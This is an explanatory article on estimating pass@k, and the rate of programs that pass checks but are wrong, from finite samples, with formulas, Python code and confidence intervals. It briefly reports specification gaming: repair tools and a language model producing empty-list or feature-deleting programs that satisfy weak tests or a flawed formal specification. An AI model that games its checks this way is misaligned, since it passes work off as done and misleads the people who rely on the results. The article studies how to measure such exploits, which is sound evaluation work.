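# Estimating pass@k and the rate of test-passing but wrong programs from finite samples

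## What do pass@k and the rate of passing but wrong programs measure?

Pass@k measures how well a program generator does when it has several tries at the same task. It is the probability that at least one of k generated programs passes an automatic check. The check is usually a suite of unit tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and compare its output with the expected output. Researchers mostly use pass@k to evaluate large language models that write code. Some programs pass the check but are still wrong, so a second rate is needed to measure how common they are.

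A task is a description of the program someone wants. Each time a generator runs, it produces one candidate program, called an attempt, which a checker accepts or rejects. Because a language model picks its words partly at random, running it again on the same prompt usually gives a different program. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) made up to 10,000 attempts per task. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real issues from software projects on GitHub, they made up to 250. The open model they used passed the projects' tests on 15.9% of the issues with one attempt each, and on 56% with 250.

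### A sorting program that returns nothing

Suppose the task is to sort a list of numbers, and the checker tests only whether the output is in ascending order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list is wrong, but it passes because an empty list has no two neighbours in the wrong order. So does a program that always returns a list containing only the number 7. The checker's specification is incomplete because it doesn't require the output to contain the same elements as the input.

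GenProg, a system that repairs buggy software by mutating the code until the tests pass, has produced wrong programs that pass their tests. In a keynote talk, *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, Weimer (2013) described how MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a faulty sorting program with tests that checked only for sorted order. The repaired program always output the empty set. (*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) retells the case.) More tests led to a better repair. The talk also describes a small web server with a security hole in its handling of POST requests, which browsers send when someone submits a form. With five tests, GenProg closed the hole by removing POST altogether. Adding a sixth test was enough to get a good repair.

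A program can be proved to meet its formal specification and still be wrong, because the specification itself can be wrong. A formal specification states in a logical language what a program must do, and a proof checker such as Lean verifies a mathematical proof that the program does it for every possible input, which no test suite can cover. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave language models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. One specification was meant to describe sorting a list and removing duplicates. It required the result to be sorted, and any number x to be in the result exactly when x is in the input and occurs once in the result. One model wrote a program that returns the empty list and proved that it met the specification. For an empty result, "x is in the result" and "x occurs once in the result" are both false for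 every x, so the two sides of the condition always agree. Whoever wrote the specification presumably wanted two separate conditions (the result has the same members as the input, and each appears once) and lost the first by combining them.

A complete specification of plain sorting is short. *Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq* (2026) defines a sorting algorithm as any function f such that, for every list l, f(l) is sorted and is a permutation of l. The permutation condition rules out returning an empty list for a non-empty input. It also rules out subtler failures, such as turning 2, 1, 2 into 1, 2, which keeps every distinct value but drops a duplicate.

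*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) classes proof checkers as oracles, free of false positives, because a proof the checker verifies is certain to be correct. That is right about the proof, but the theorem may not be the one somebody wanted, as the empty list shows. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of successful outputs by hand and judged roughly 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% poorly translated from their originals. Both figures count faulty specifications rather than wrong programs, since a program can meet a weak specification and still be right. From here on, "correct" means that a program does what was intended, whether or not it passes the checker.

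### Where the terms come from

A program that passes its tests, whether or not it is correct, is usually called "plausible", a term from automated program repair. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, define a plausible patch as one that produces correct outputs for all inputs in the test suite. GenProg's developers had reported fixes for 55 of 105 defects, but Qi and colleagues found plausible patches for only 18 of those 55 and correct patches for 2. For the other 37, no reported patch produced correct outputs even for the suite's own inputs. These patches had been counted as fixes because of errors in the testing set-up, such as scripts that checked only whether the program exited without an error code. Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 104 were equivalent to a single deletion of functionality.

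A plausible-but-wrong program is one that the checker accepts but that does not do what was intended. The checker need not be a set of tests. *Smart Contract Repair* (2019) explains that a repair tool works from an incomplete description of the intended behaviour, which may consist of tests, assertions or known vulnerabilities, and that a plausible patch satisfies that description. An incomplete formal specification can serve the same purpose. A wrong program that passes because of a gap in the checker, as the empty list does in the sorting example, is commonly called an "exploit". The word does not imply intent, since GenProg only mutates code and keeps the versions that score well.

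Pass@k comes from work on translating line-by-line pseudocode into C++. In *SPoC*, Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019) reported the "success rate at B", the fraction of test examples for which their system generated an accepted program within B trials. Their best method reached 44.7% with 100 trials. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) credited the metric to them under the name pass@k and made it standard. Their model, Codex, solved 28.8% of the 164 problems in a new benchmark, HumanEval, with one sample per problem, and 70.2% with 100 samples per problem.

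The two measures differ in how they treat wrong programs that pass tests. The search in SPoC stopped at the first program that passed a set of public tests, and that program then had to pass hidden tests as well. A wrong program that passed the public tests could therefore end the search and make the system fail the example. Chen and colleagues count a problem as solved if any of the k samples passes its unit tests, and they call every passing sample correct. HumanEval has an average of only 7.7 tests per problem, so a sample they call correct may still be wrong.

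### The quantities and how they relate

Take one task. Every attempt ends in exactly one of three ways:

- the checker accepts the program and it is correct, with probability a;
- the checker accepts the program and it is wrong, with probability w;
- the checker rejects the program, with probability 1 − s, where s = a + w.

The chance that the checker rejects k attempts in a row is (1 − s)^k. Pass@k is the chance that this does not happen:

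pass@k = 1 − (1 − s)^k

Chen and colleagues show three HumanEval problems on which a single Codex sample passes with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. With ten attempts, the formula gives probabilities of at least one pass of nearly 1, 0.84 and 0.05. With a hundred attempts, the hardest problem reaches 0.39. For a benchmark, pass@k is the average of these per-task values, which can differ from the formula applied to the average single-attempt rate. At k = 10, the average over the three problems is 0.63, whereas putting their average single-attempt rate of 0.36 into the formula would give 0.99. In practice nobody knows s, and estimating pass@k from a finite set of attempts requires care.

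The same argument works for wrong programs. Write wrong@k for the probability that at least one of k attempts is a program that the checker accepts and that is wrong:

wrong@k = 1 − (1 − w)^k

Pass@k depends only on the sum s = a + w, so it can't distinguish a generator that solves the task from one that exploits the checker. If no attempt at a task is ever correct (a = 0) but one in a hundred returns an empty list that the checker accepts (w = 0.01), pass@500 is 0.99. Someone who saw only that number would think the task was solved, even though none of the sampled programs are correct. Brown and colleagues separate coverage, the fraction of problems that some sample solves, from precision, the ability to pick out the correct samples. They treat precision as solved when unit tests or a proof checker are available, but that holds only while w is negligible next to a.

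People confuse the wrong share with the false positive rate. The wrong share is the fraction of accepted programs that are wrong, w/s on one task. The false positive rate is the fraction of wrong programs that the checker accepts. Only their denominators differ, but their values can be far apart. Suppose a = 0.02, w = 0.002, and the checker never rejects a correct program. In 1,000 attempts, we expect 20 correct programs and 980 wrong ones, 2 of which the checker accepts. The false positive rate is 2 in 980, about 0.2%, which makes the checker look excellent, but the wrong share is 2 in 22, about 9%. If the generator were a hundred times less likely to be correct, with a = 0.0002 and the same w, the false positive rate would barely change, but the wrong share would rise to 91%. Users therefore can't infer much about the accepted programs from a checker's false positive rate unless they also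 know how often the generator is right.

Papers use "false positive rate" for different quantities. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) divides by the number of truly incorrect cases. Its deliberately faulty unit-test checker accepted 55.7% of the 100 incorrect programs it was given, so the false positive rate was 55.7% and the wrong share was 100%. Stroebl and colleagues use the term for the proportion of wrong programs among those that pass, which is the wrong share. *Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models in Automated Program Repair* (2025) reports "precision", the number of correctly patched bugs divided by the number of plausibly patched ones. This is close to one minus the wrong share, but it counts bugs, whereas w/s counts attempts. All of these figures require some way to tell that an accepted program is wrong, which the checker can't provide because it accepted the program.

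### Any wrong program, or the first one?

As k grows, people worry about two things. One is that at least one of the k attempts will be a wrong program that the checker accepts, which is what wrong@k measures. The other is that the first program the checker accepts will be wrong, which is what matters to someone who samples until a program passes and then uses it.

The second probability follows in a few steps. For attempt number j to be the first accepted one and also wrong, the checker must reject the j − 1 attempts before it, which has probability (1 − s)^(j − 1), and attempt j must then be accepted and wrong, with probability w. Adding up w(1 − s)^(j − 1) for j from 1 to k gives a geometric series with the sum

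P(first accepted program is wrong) = (w/s)(1 − (1 − s)^k)

This is the wrong share multiplied by pass@k. For the task with a = 0.02 and w = 0.002:

| Attempts k | pass@k | wrong@k | First accepted program is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.022 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | about 1 | 0.86 | 0.09 |

Up to about ten attempts the two risks are nearly equal. Then they part. Wrong@k keeps climbing towards 1, as it must whenever w is above zero. Brown and colleagues remark that with unlimited samples, any model that gives every sequence some probability will eventually solve everything, and the same reasoning guarantees that it will eventually produce every exploit. The risk for the first accepted program levels off at w/s, here one in eleven. On a single task, further attempts neither push it above that level nor bring it down. (Across a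 benchmark the picture changes, because tasks differ in both a and w.)

Which number to use depends on what happens to the accepted programs. If a user stops at the first one, wrong@1,000 = 0.86 greatly overstates the risk. If a developer collects every accepted program as training data, the probability that the first accepted program is wrong understates the risk, since a thousand attempts will on average add two wrong programs and twenty correct ones to the data. The risk can be higher still if someone then selects among the accepted programs. For example, someone who keeps the fastest accepted sorting program will very likely end up with the one that returns an empty list.

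Stroebl and colleagues point out that, because of this ceiling, a weaker model cannot catch up with a stronger one by resampling, however many samples it draws, if the stronger model's single-attempt accuracy is higher than the probability that the weaker model's accepted program is correct. In the example, that probability is 1 − w/s, or about 0.91. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) cites the same bound and builds on it.

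### The assumption behind the formulas

Everything above assumes that attempts on a task are independent and have the same a and w. This is easy to arrange for a language model by keeping the prompt, model and sampling settings fixed and starting every attempt afresh. An attempt can be a long exchange between the model and its software tools, as in the SWE-bench Lite experiment, where Brown and colleagues ran these exchanges independently of one another.

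Many published numbers that look like pass@k measure something else. Bursuc and colleagues allowed five tries on most tasks, but each retry included the error message from the previous try, so the success rate after five is not pass@5. SPoC's search tried candidates in order of estimated probability instead of drawing them at random. Chen and colleagues found that one of their models did best at a sampling temperature (the setting for how random the output is) of 0.2 for k = 1 and 0.8 for k = 100. A curve that uses the best temperature at each k combines different values of s, so no single 1 − (1 − s)^k describes it. If an analyst removes duplicates, so that a wrong patch generated fifty times counts once, the proportion of wrong patches among the distinct ones no longer estimates w/s.

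The formula for the first accepted program can be far off for ordered search, and sometimes the first program to pass is correct much more often than the formula predicts. Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, studied two repair systems, SPR and Prophet, on 69 defects. In most of the software they examined, patches that passed the tests typically outnumbered correct ones by hundreds to one or more, so a passing patch drawn at random would almost always be wrong. Yet of the 19 defects for which the basic search space contained a correct patch, the first patch to pass was correct for 11 with SPR, which ranks candidates by hand-written rules, and for 15 with Prophet, which learned its ranking from successful human patches. Enlarging the search space often made both systems find correct patches for fewer defects, partly because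 a wrong patch passed before the correct one was reached.

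## How is pass@k estimated without bias?

An analyst who wants to estimate pass@k doesn't know s, the chance that the checker accepts a single attempt, and has only a count: out of n attempts on a task, the checker accepted c. The obvious estimate puts the observed rate c/n in place of s:

plug-in estimate = 1 − (1 − c/n)^k

An estimator is unbiased if its average over many repetitions of the experiment equals the true value. The observed rate c/n is an unbiased estimate of s, but the plug-in estimate of pass@k is too low on average for every k above 1.

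### Why the plug-in estimate is too low

If each attempt at a task passes with probability s = 0.5, the true pass@2 is 0.75. In two attempts, the number of passes is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, and the plug-in estimates are 0, 0.75 and 1. The expected estimate is 0.625, which is too low because one pass fewer than the expected number lowers the estimate by 0.75, while one more raises it by only 0.25.

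The general reason is Jensen's inequality: for a convex function (one whose graph bends upwards), the average of the function's values is at least the function's value at the average. The function (1 − x)^k is convex for k of 2 or more, because its second derivative, k(k − 1)(1 − x)^(k − 2), is never negative between 0 and 1. Since c/n averages s,

E[(1 − c/n)^k] ≥ (1 − s)^k

where E means the average over repetitions. The plug-in method therefore overestimates the chance that all k attempts fail and underestimates pass@k.

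Chen and colleagues found that the plug-in estimate falls short consistently, and that the gap doesn't fully close even when n is more than five times k. A second-order expansion shows roughly how large it is:

bias ≈ −[k(k − 1)/(2n)] · s(1 − s)^(k − 1)

The plug-in estimate falls furthest below pass@k on tasks with s near 1/k, where the gap is about 0.18 · k/n. That is still almost 0.04 when n = 5k, and n must be about 18k to get it below 0.01. For example, if s = 0.01, pass@100 is 0.634. The plug-in estimate averages 0.547 from 200 attempts, the number Chen and colleagues made per task, 0.598 from 500 attempts, and 0.616 from 1,000. Two laboratories using this estimate could therefore report different scores for the same model just because one of them sampled more.

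The plug-in formula gives the chance of at least one pass when someone draws k results from the pool of n with replacement, so the same attempt can come up twice. A repeated attempt adds no new chance of success. A hundred draws from 200 attempts contain only about 79 different attempts on average, so the formula measures the success of a smaller search than 100 separate attempts.

The direction of the error depends on the metric. Some evaluations of AI agents report pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed, which is s^k on one task. Like (1 − s)^k, this function is convex, but it isn't subtracted from 1, so plugging in c/n makes the result too high on average. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) notes this upward bias for pass^k and a downward bias for the average of pass@1 up to pass@k.

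### Averaging over subsets

One unbiased method, already in use before Chen and colleagues wrote, is to make exactly k attempts at each task and record 1 if any of them passes and 0 otherwise. By definition, this score averages to pass@k. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, calls the method biased for small samples, but Chen and colleagues list it as unbiased. The method has high variance because each task contributes only a 0 or a 1.

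With n attempts available, an analyst could look at just the first k and ignore the rest. But the first k have no special status. Any other k attempts, chosen without looking at the results, would do equally well, so the natural step is to use every possible choice and average:

1. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k attempts out of n, where C(n, k) is the binomial coefficient.
2. A chosen subset contains no pass only if all its members come from the n − c failures. There are C(n − c, k) such subsets, or none if n − c is smaller than k.
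3. The share of subsets with at least one pass is therefore

unbiased estimate = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

For n = 20, c = 2 and k = 5, 8,568 of the 15,504 possible subsets of five attempts contain no pass. The unbiased estimate is therefore 1 − 8,568/15,504, or about 0.447, while the plug-in estimate is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 0.410. The difference is larger when k is a bigger fraction of n. For ten attempts with three passes and k = 5, *Statistics for AI/ML, Part 4*, by leehanchung, gives an unbiased estimate of 0.917 and a plug-in estimate of 0.832.

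To prove that the new estimate is unbiased, fix any one subset of k attempts. Its members are k independent attempts, so the probability that it contains a pass is 1 − (1 − s)^k. Every subset has this same probability, and the average of quantities that all have the same expected value has that expected value too. The subsets overlap heavily, but overlap affects only the variance. Chen and colleagues reach the same result by algebra. They write out the expected share of all-failure subsets as a sum over the possible numbers of passes i:

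Σ [C(n − i, k)/C(n, k)] · C(n, i) s^i (1 − s)^(n − i), for i from 0 to n − k

The three binomial terms combine to C(n − k, i), because choosing i passes and then k failures from the rest is equivalent to choosing the k failures first and then the i passes. Taking (1 − s)^k out of the sum leaves the probabilities of all possible pass counts in n − k attempts, which add up to 1. So the expected share is (1 − s)^k.

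Both arguments require k to be at most n. For larger k, there are no subsets of size k to average over, and any estimate needs an assumption beyond the data.

An unbiased estimator gives the true value on average over many repetitions, but any single estimate can still be far from it. The table shows possible estimates from 20 attempts on a task with s = 0.1, where the true pass@5 is 0.410.

| Passes c | Probability of this count | Unbiased estimate | Plug-in estimate |
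|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.122 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.270 | 0.250 | 0.226 |
| 2 | 0.285 | 0.447 | 0.410 |
| 3 | 0.190 | 0.601 | 0.556 |
| 4 | 0.090 | 0.718 | 0.672 |
| 5 or more | 0.043 | 0.806 or more | 0.763 or more |
| Average | | 0.410 | 0.378 |

Averaged over all counts, the unbiased estimate equals the true pass@k, while the plug-in estimate is 0.032 too low. The unbiased estimate can still be wrong for a particular count. At c = 2 it is too high, and the plug-in estimate is exactly right.

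### Why no other unbiased estimator has lower variance

Only one function of c is unbiased for pass@k, so no rival based on c can have lower variance. Suppose there were two, and call their difference d(c). It would have to average zero whatever s is:

Σ d(i) C(n, i) s^i (1 − s)^(n − i) = 0, for every s between 0 and 1

Dividing by (1 − s)^n turns the left side into a polynomial in s/(1 − s). A polynomial that is zero over a whole range has only zero coefficients, so d(i) = 0 for every i, and the two estimators are the same.

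Some estimators, such as the "first k" method, also use the order of the attempts. Once c is fixed, every order of passes and failures is equally likely, so the order adds no information about s. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states, with a short proof, the Rao-Blackwell theorem, which implies that averaging an unbiased estimator over these orders keeps it unbiased and never raises its variance. Averaging the "first k" method this way produces the subset formula.

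Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give an exact expression for the variance on one task:

Σ [C(k, r) C(n − k, k − r)/C(n, k)] · [(1 − s)^(2k − r) − (1 − s)^(2k)], for r from 1 to k

The first bracket is the probability that two randomly chosen subsets share exactly r attempts, and the second is the covariance due to those shared attempts. For s = 0.1 and k = 5, the standard deviation is 0.49 with five attempts, 0.33 with ten and 0.23 with twenty. Splitting the twenty attempts into four separate blocks of five and averaging the four results would give 0.25, so using overlapping subsets adds some precision.

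When k equals n, there is only one subset, so the estimate for each task is again 0 or 1. *FATE* (2025), a benchmark of formal algebra proofs, reports pass@64 from 64 attempts, and *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports pass@256 from 256. These figures are unbiased, but they are the noisiest points on their curves for tasks the model rarely solves. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) recommends making at least two to four times as many attempts as the largest k.

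On a single task, a biased estimator can have a smaller typical error than an unbiased one. In the example with twenty attempts, the plug-in estimate has a standard deviation of 0.21, compared with 0.23 for the unbiased estimate, and its mean squared error is slightly lower even though that includes the bias. The unbiased formula is useful when results are averaged over a benchmark, because averaging reduces random error but not bias. If all 164 HumanEval tasks had s = 0.1, averaging would shrink the random error to below 0.02 with either method, but the plug-in average would still be 0.032 too low.

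### Computing it

The binomial coefficients get very large. C(200, 100) has 59 digits, and C(10,000, 5,000) is far beyond what ordinary floating-point numbers can hold. Cancelling the factorials leaves a product of only c terms:

C(n − c, k)/C(n, k) = Π (1 − k/j), for j from n − c + 1 to n

In the example this is (1 − 5/19)(1 − 5/20), or 0.553. Chen and colleagues published code that works this way, and Hugging Face's *code eval*, a widely available evaluation tool, uses the same method. In plain Python it takes a short loop:

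```python
def pass_at_k(n, c, k):
    """n attempts on one task, c of them accepted, k <= n."""
    all_fail = 1.0
    for j in range(n - c + 1, n + 1):
        all_fail *= 1 - k / j
    return 1 - all_fail
```

If there are fewer than k failures, the product includes the factor 1 − k/k, which is zero, so the estimate is 1. The analyst applies the function to each task and then averages the results, rather than pooling the counts of all tasks first. The function doesn't check that k is at most n. Hugging Face's tool does, and it reports no pass@k if any task has fewer than k attempts.

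### The same formula for wrong programs

The proof works for any definition of "pass", as long as every attempt passes independently and with the same probability. *HLS-Eval* (Abi-Karam and Hao, 2025), a benchmark for hardware design code, uses the formula for four events: the code can be extracted from the model's answer, it compiles, it passes its tests, and a tool can turn it into a circuit. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) counts attempts that pass the tests and also get an acceptable score from a scanner for insecure code.

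To estimate wrong@k, let c be the number of wrong attempts that the checker accepted. The estimator's expected value is then 1 − (1 − w)^k, by the same proof with w in place of s. The difficulty is finding out which accepted programs are wrong.

Suppose the checker accepts 22 of 1,000 attempts, and 2 of the 22 are wrong. The estimate is 0.90 for pass@100 and 0.19 for wrong@100. The subset argument also gives the probability that the first accepted program is wrong. In a random ordering, each of the 22 accepted programs is equally likely to come first, so the estimate is 2/22 times that of pass@100, or about 0.08.

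If nobody found a wrong program among the accepted ones, then c = 0 and the estimate is zero for every k up to n, because no subset contains such a program. This happens often when w is small. With w = 0.002 and 200 attempts, the true wrong@100 is 0.18, but about two times out of three the sample contains no accepted wrong program and the estimate is 0. With one such program in the sample the estimate is 0.5, and with two it is 0.75. Unbiasedness means only that the estimates average 0.18 over repeated samples. An estimate of zero means that no accepted wrong program was found in n attempts, but w may still be above zero.

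### Common misuses

The formula requires independent attempts under one fixed set-up and an n chosen in advance. Published evaluations and everyday practice depart from these conditions in several ways.

Changing the prompt or the temperature between attempts breaks the assumption that every attempt has the same s. Suppose an analyst makes ten attempts with a prompt that never works and ten with a prompt that works 20% of the time. The true pass@10 is 0 for the first prompt and 0.89 for the second. Feeding all twenty attempts into the formula gives 0.66 on average, which is wrong for both prompts. *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?* (2026) defines pass@k at one temperature, with identically distributed attempts. An analyst can still try several temperatures if each gets its own estimate. But reporting only the highest estimate gives a figure that is too high on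 average, because the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be one that was raised by luck. Estimating pass@k again from fresh attempts at the chosen temperature removes this bias.

Counting test cases as attempts is a cruder mistake. Jiang, Zheng and colleagues describe an implementation that sets n to the number of unit tests and c to the number that one program passes. A program that passes 4 of 10 tests then gets a "pass@5" of 0.976, and one that passes 2 of 5 gets 1.0, although both programs fail their task. In a simulation with three artificial agents, this faulty calculation gave scores of 0.96 to 0.98, while the correct one, using eight independent runs per task, gave 0.00 to 0.12. Because the agents were simulated, these figures indicate how large the error can be but are little evidence of how common it is. A similar gap appeared in a small trial with a real coding agent on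 five SWE-bench tasks. The agent's programs passed 80% of the hidden tests on average, but the agent solved only one task.

Comparing models requires the same limits on each attempt. A cap on time, output length or tool use changes s, and more attempts can't always make up for a tight cap. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, give the example of an agent asked for the nationality of a film's director. The agent has to search for the director and then for that person's nationality, so if each attempt is limited to one search, it can't find the answer by searching, however many attempts it makes. They therefore make the cap part of the metric and run 64 new attempts per question for each cap. An attempt that hits the cap counts as a failure, and leaving it out of n would inflate the estimate.

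Equal k doesn't mean equal compute either. *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?* (2026) measured one prover on miniF2F, a set of formalised competition problems, and found that it averaged 395 tokens (word fragments) per attempt in its direct mode and 3,763 when it wrote out its reasoning. One remedy, from *FATE*, is to compare models at an equal product of model size, output length and number of attempts.

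A comparison between models given different numbers of attempts can still be informative if the model with fewer attempts scores higher, because pass@k never falls as k grows. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) reports 89.8% on miniF2F for its smaller model at k = 2,048, against 88.9% for a much larger model at k = 8,192. The smaller model scored higher with a quarter of the attempts, though the difference is about two problems out of 244 and may be chance. If it had scored lower, it would be unclear whether the model or the number of attempts was responsible.

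Stopping as soon as an attempt passes saves money, but it makes n depend on the results. The last attempt is then always a pass, so c/n is too high on average. Its average is 0.26 when s = 0.1 and 0.047 when s = 0.01. *Inverse Sampling for Nonasymptotic Sequential Estimation of Bounded Variable Means* (2007) notes that the bias can be considerable when the required number of passes is small. If sampling stops at the m-th pass, with m at least 2, then (m − 1)/(n − 1) is an unbiased estimate of s, because it drops the final attempt from both counts. *Stopping Rules for Monte Carlo Methods* (2025) reports a close variant, (m − 1)/n.

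Someone who stops at the first pass can still estimate pass@k without bias if they fixed a maximum number of attempts beforehand. For any k up to that maximum, they record 1 if the first pass came within the first k attempts and 0 otherwise. This is the "first k" method, which has high variance. Stopping at the first pass also works for estimating the probability that the first accepted program is wrong. Estimating wrong@k requires continuing after the first acceptance, because a wrong program may be accepted later.

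The maximum number of model calls must be set independently of the results. *Solving Formal Math Problems by Decomposition and Iterative Reflection* (2025) gives a proving system's budget as the largest number of calls it used on any problem it solved, which is the smallest budget that fits every success in that run. In a second run with this budget, some of the hardest problems would probably need more calls and count as failures. The success rate also isn't pass@k, because the system repairs its earlier proofs, so its calls depend on one another.

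Giving up early on tasks that look hopeless has the opposite effect. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), which develops stopping rules for language model evaluations, warns that a string of failures can end the sampling before a rare success appears. Suppose an analyst plans 100 attempts per task but abandons any task on which the first ten fail. For a task with s = 0.01, the observed rate averages 0.0019, less than a fifth of the true value. In a search for exploits, the same rule would miss most of the rare ones.

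## How uncertain is the estimate?

An estimate of pass@k can be off for two reasons. A different set of attempts would have given different counts, and a different set of tasks would have given a different average. Making more attempts per task reduces only the error from the attempts.

### Few attempts or few tasks?

Suppose a laboratory reports a pass@10 of 0.80 on HumanEval. Anyone who repeats the evaluation will use the same 164 tasks, so only the attempts will differ, and with enough attempts per task the uncertainty becomes negligible. If the laboratory instead claims that its model solves 80% of short Python tasks within ten attempts, the choice of tasks adds uncertainty too. A different set of 164 such tasks would have given a different score, and more attempts on the original tasks can't reduce that uncertainty.

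To estimate how often a generator exploits one task's checker, an analyst needs more attempts at that task. To estimate how often users will run into exploits on new tasks, the analyst also needs more tasks, because the result may depend heavily on a few that happen to have weak checkers.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks as a random draw from an imagined infinite supply, which splits the variance into two parts. Let M be the number of tasks, q a task's true pass@k, and v the variance of its estimate over repeated sets of n attempts. The variance of the benchmark average is then

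for a claim about tasks of this kind: (variance of q + mean of v)/M

for a claim about this benchmark: (mean of v)/M

In Miller's worked example, k is 1 and the success rates of the tasks range evenly from 0 to 1. The variance of q is then 1/12 and the mean of v is 1/(6n). For 164 tasks, this gives the following standard errors (the standard deviation of the estimate, in percentage points):

| Attempts per task | This benchmark | Tasks of this kind |
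|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 2.3 |

Increasing the number of attempts from 20 to 100 cuts the error for the benchmark itself by more than half but hardly changes the error for tasks of this kind in general. For pass@10 on the same tasks, the error that remains however many attempts are made is lower, about 1.5 points, but getting equally close to that minimum takes roughly three times as many attempts.

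Lowering the sampling temperature doesn't solve the problem. In another of Miller's examples, with true-or-false questions, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 makes the model get each question either always right or always wrong. This removes the attempt noise but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4.

Pooling all attempts as if each came from a separate task understates the error. *sudo L7* (2026), a test of coding agents on 60 tasks with three attempts each, gives the 95% margin of error at a 50% pass rate for two extremes, and real benchmarks lie between them. If all tasks are equally hard, the 180 attempts are as informative as one attempt at each of 180 tasks, and the margin is 7.3 points. If an agent always passes some tasks and always fails the rest, the repeats add no information and the margin is 12.7 points.

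### An interval for one task

On a single task, the only source of error is random variation among the attempts. If c of n attempts pass, a confidence interval gives a range for p, the unknown probability that an attempt passes. A method for computing 95% confidence intervals should produce ranges that contain the true p in 95% of repeated samples. The percentage it actually achieves is called its coverage.

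The usual textbook recipe relies on a normal approximation:

c/n ± 1.96 √[(c/n)(1 − c/n)/n]

For 2 passes in 20 attempts, the 95% Wald interval is −0.03 to 0.23, which includes impossible values. With rare events, it can fail badly even in large samples. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated its coverage, the probability that it contains the true rate, for a true rate of 0.005. Coverage climbs slowly to 0.945 at n = 591, then drops to 0.792 at n = 592. It drops because the interval for a sample with exactly one pass just reaches 0.005 at 591 attempts but falls just short at 592, and about 15% of samples have exactly one pass. Another 5% have none, and their interval runs from 0 to 0, so it misses the true rate at either sample size.

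For the exploit rate used earlier, w = 0.002, two in three samples of 200 attempts contain no exploit. The normal interval then has zero width, so its coverage is about 33% instead of 95%. (A count of zero does allow an upper bound on w, but this recipe can't supply it.)

Three other intervals are in common use:

- The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. Its lower limit is the p at which c or more passes would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper limit is the p at which c or fewer would. Its coverage is never below 95%.
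- The Wilson interval keeps the normal approximation but computes the standard error from each candidate p instead of from c/n. It contains every p for which c/n and p differ by at most 1.96 √[p(1 − p)/n], so it can't shrink to nothing or leave the range from 0 to 1.
- The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian. It starts from a Beta(½, ½) distribution for p, which the data turn into Beta(c + ½, n − c + ½), and takes the middle 95%. By convention the lower limit is 0 when c = 0 and the upper limit is 1 when c = n.

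Brown, Cai and DasGupta recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for samples of up to 40 and call Clopper–Pearson "wastefully conservative" unless guaranteed coverage is required. The guarantee is worth having for rare exploits, because the Wilson interval's coverage drops to about 84% when p is just under 0.18/n. At that rate, finding a single exploit puts the lower limit above p. The interval then overstates the exploit rate, which is safer than understating it.

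An interval for p converts directly into one for pass@k. Since 1 − (1 − p)^k rises with p, the true pass@k lies between the converted limits exactly when p lies between the original ones, and the coverage stays the same. For 2 passes in 20:

| Interval | Limits for p | Limits for pass@5 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | −0.03 to 0.23 | below 0 to 0.73 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.012 to 0.317 | 0.06 to 0.85 |
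| Wilson | 0.028 to 0.301 | 0.13 to 0.83 |
| Jeffreys | 0.021 to 0.284 | 0.10 to 0.81 |

The unbiased estimate of pass@5 from these counts was 0.447. Whichever of the last three intervals one prefers, twenty attempts leave pass@5 on this task almost undetermined. The Clopper–Pearson version takes a few lines of Python:

```python
from scipy.stats import beta

def pass_at_k_interval(n, c, k, level=0.95):
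    """Clopper-Pearson limits for pass@k on one task."""
    tail = (1 - level) / 2
    low = beta.ppf(tail, c, n - c + 1) if c > 0 else 0.0
    high = beta.ppf(1 - tail, c + 1, n - c) if c < n else 1.0
    return 1 - (1 - low) ** k, 1 - (1 - high) ** k
```

The same function works for wrong programs. In the earlier example, the checker accepted 22 of 1,000 attempts, 2 of them wrong, which gave an estimate of 0.19 for wrong@100. The Clopper–Pearson limits for w are 0.00024 and 0.0072, which give limits of 0.02 and 0.51 for wrong@100. The wrong share is 2 of the 22 accepted programs, and its Jeffreys limits are 2% and 26%. Even with 1,000 attempts, the precision depends mainly on the number of wrong programs accepted, which is only two here.

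### An interval for a benchmark

The simplest standard error for a benchmark's pass@k is the standard deviation of the per-task estimates divided by √M, where M is the number of tasks. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) plots this standard error. Its error bars include both variation between tasks and variation between repeated attempts, because attempt noise also spreads the per-task estimates apart, although the paper describes them as showing only variation between tasks. An analyst who wants an interval for tasks of this kind therefore doesn't need to add a separate term for attempt noise.

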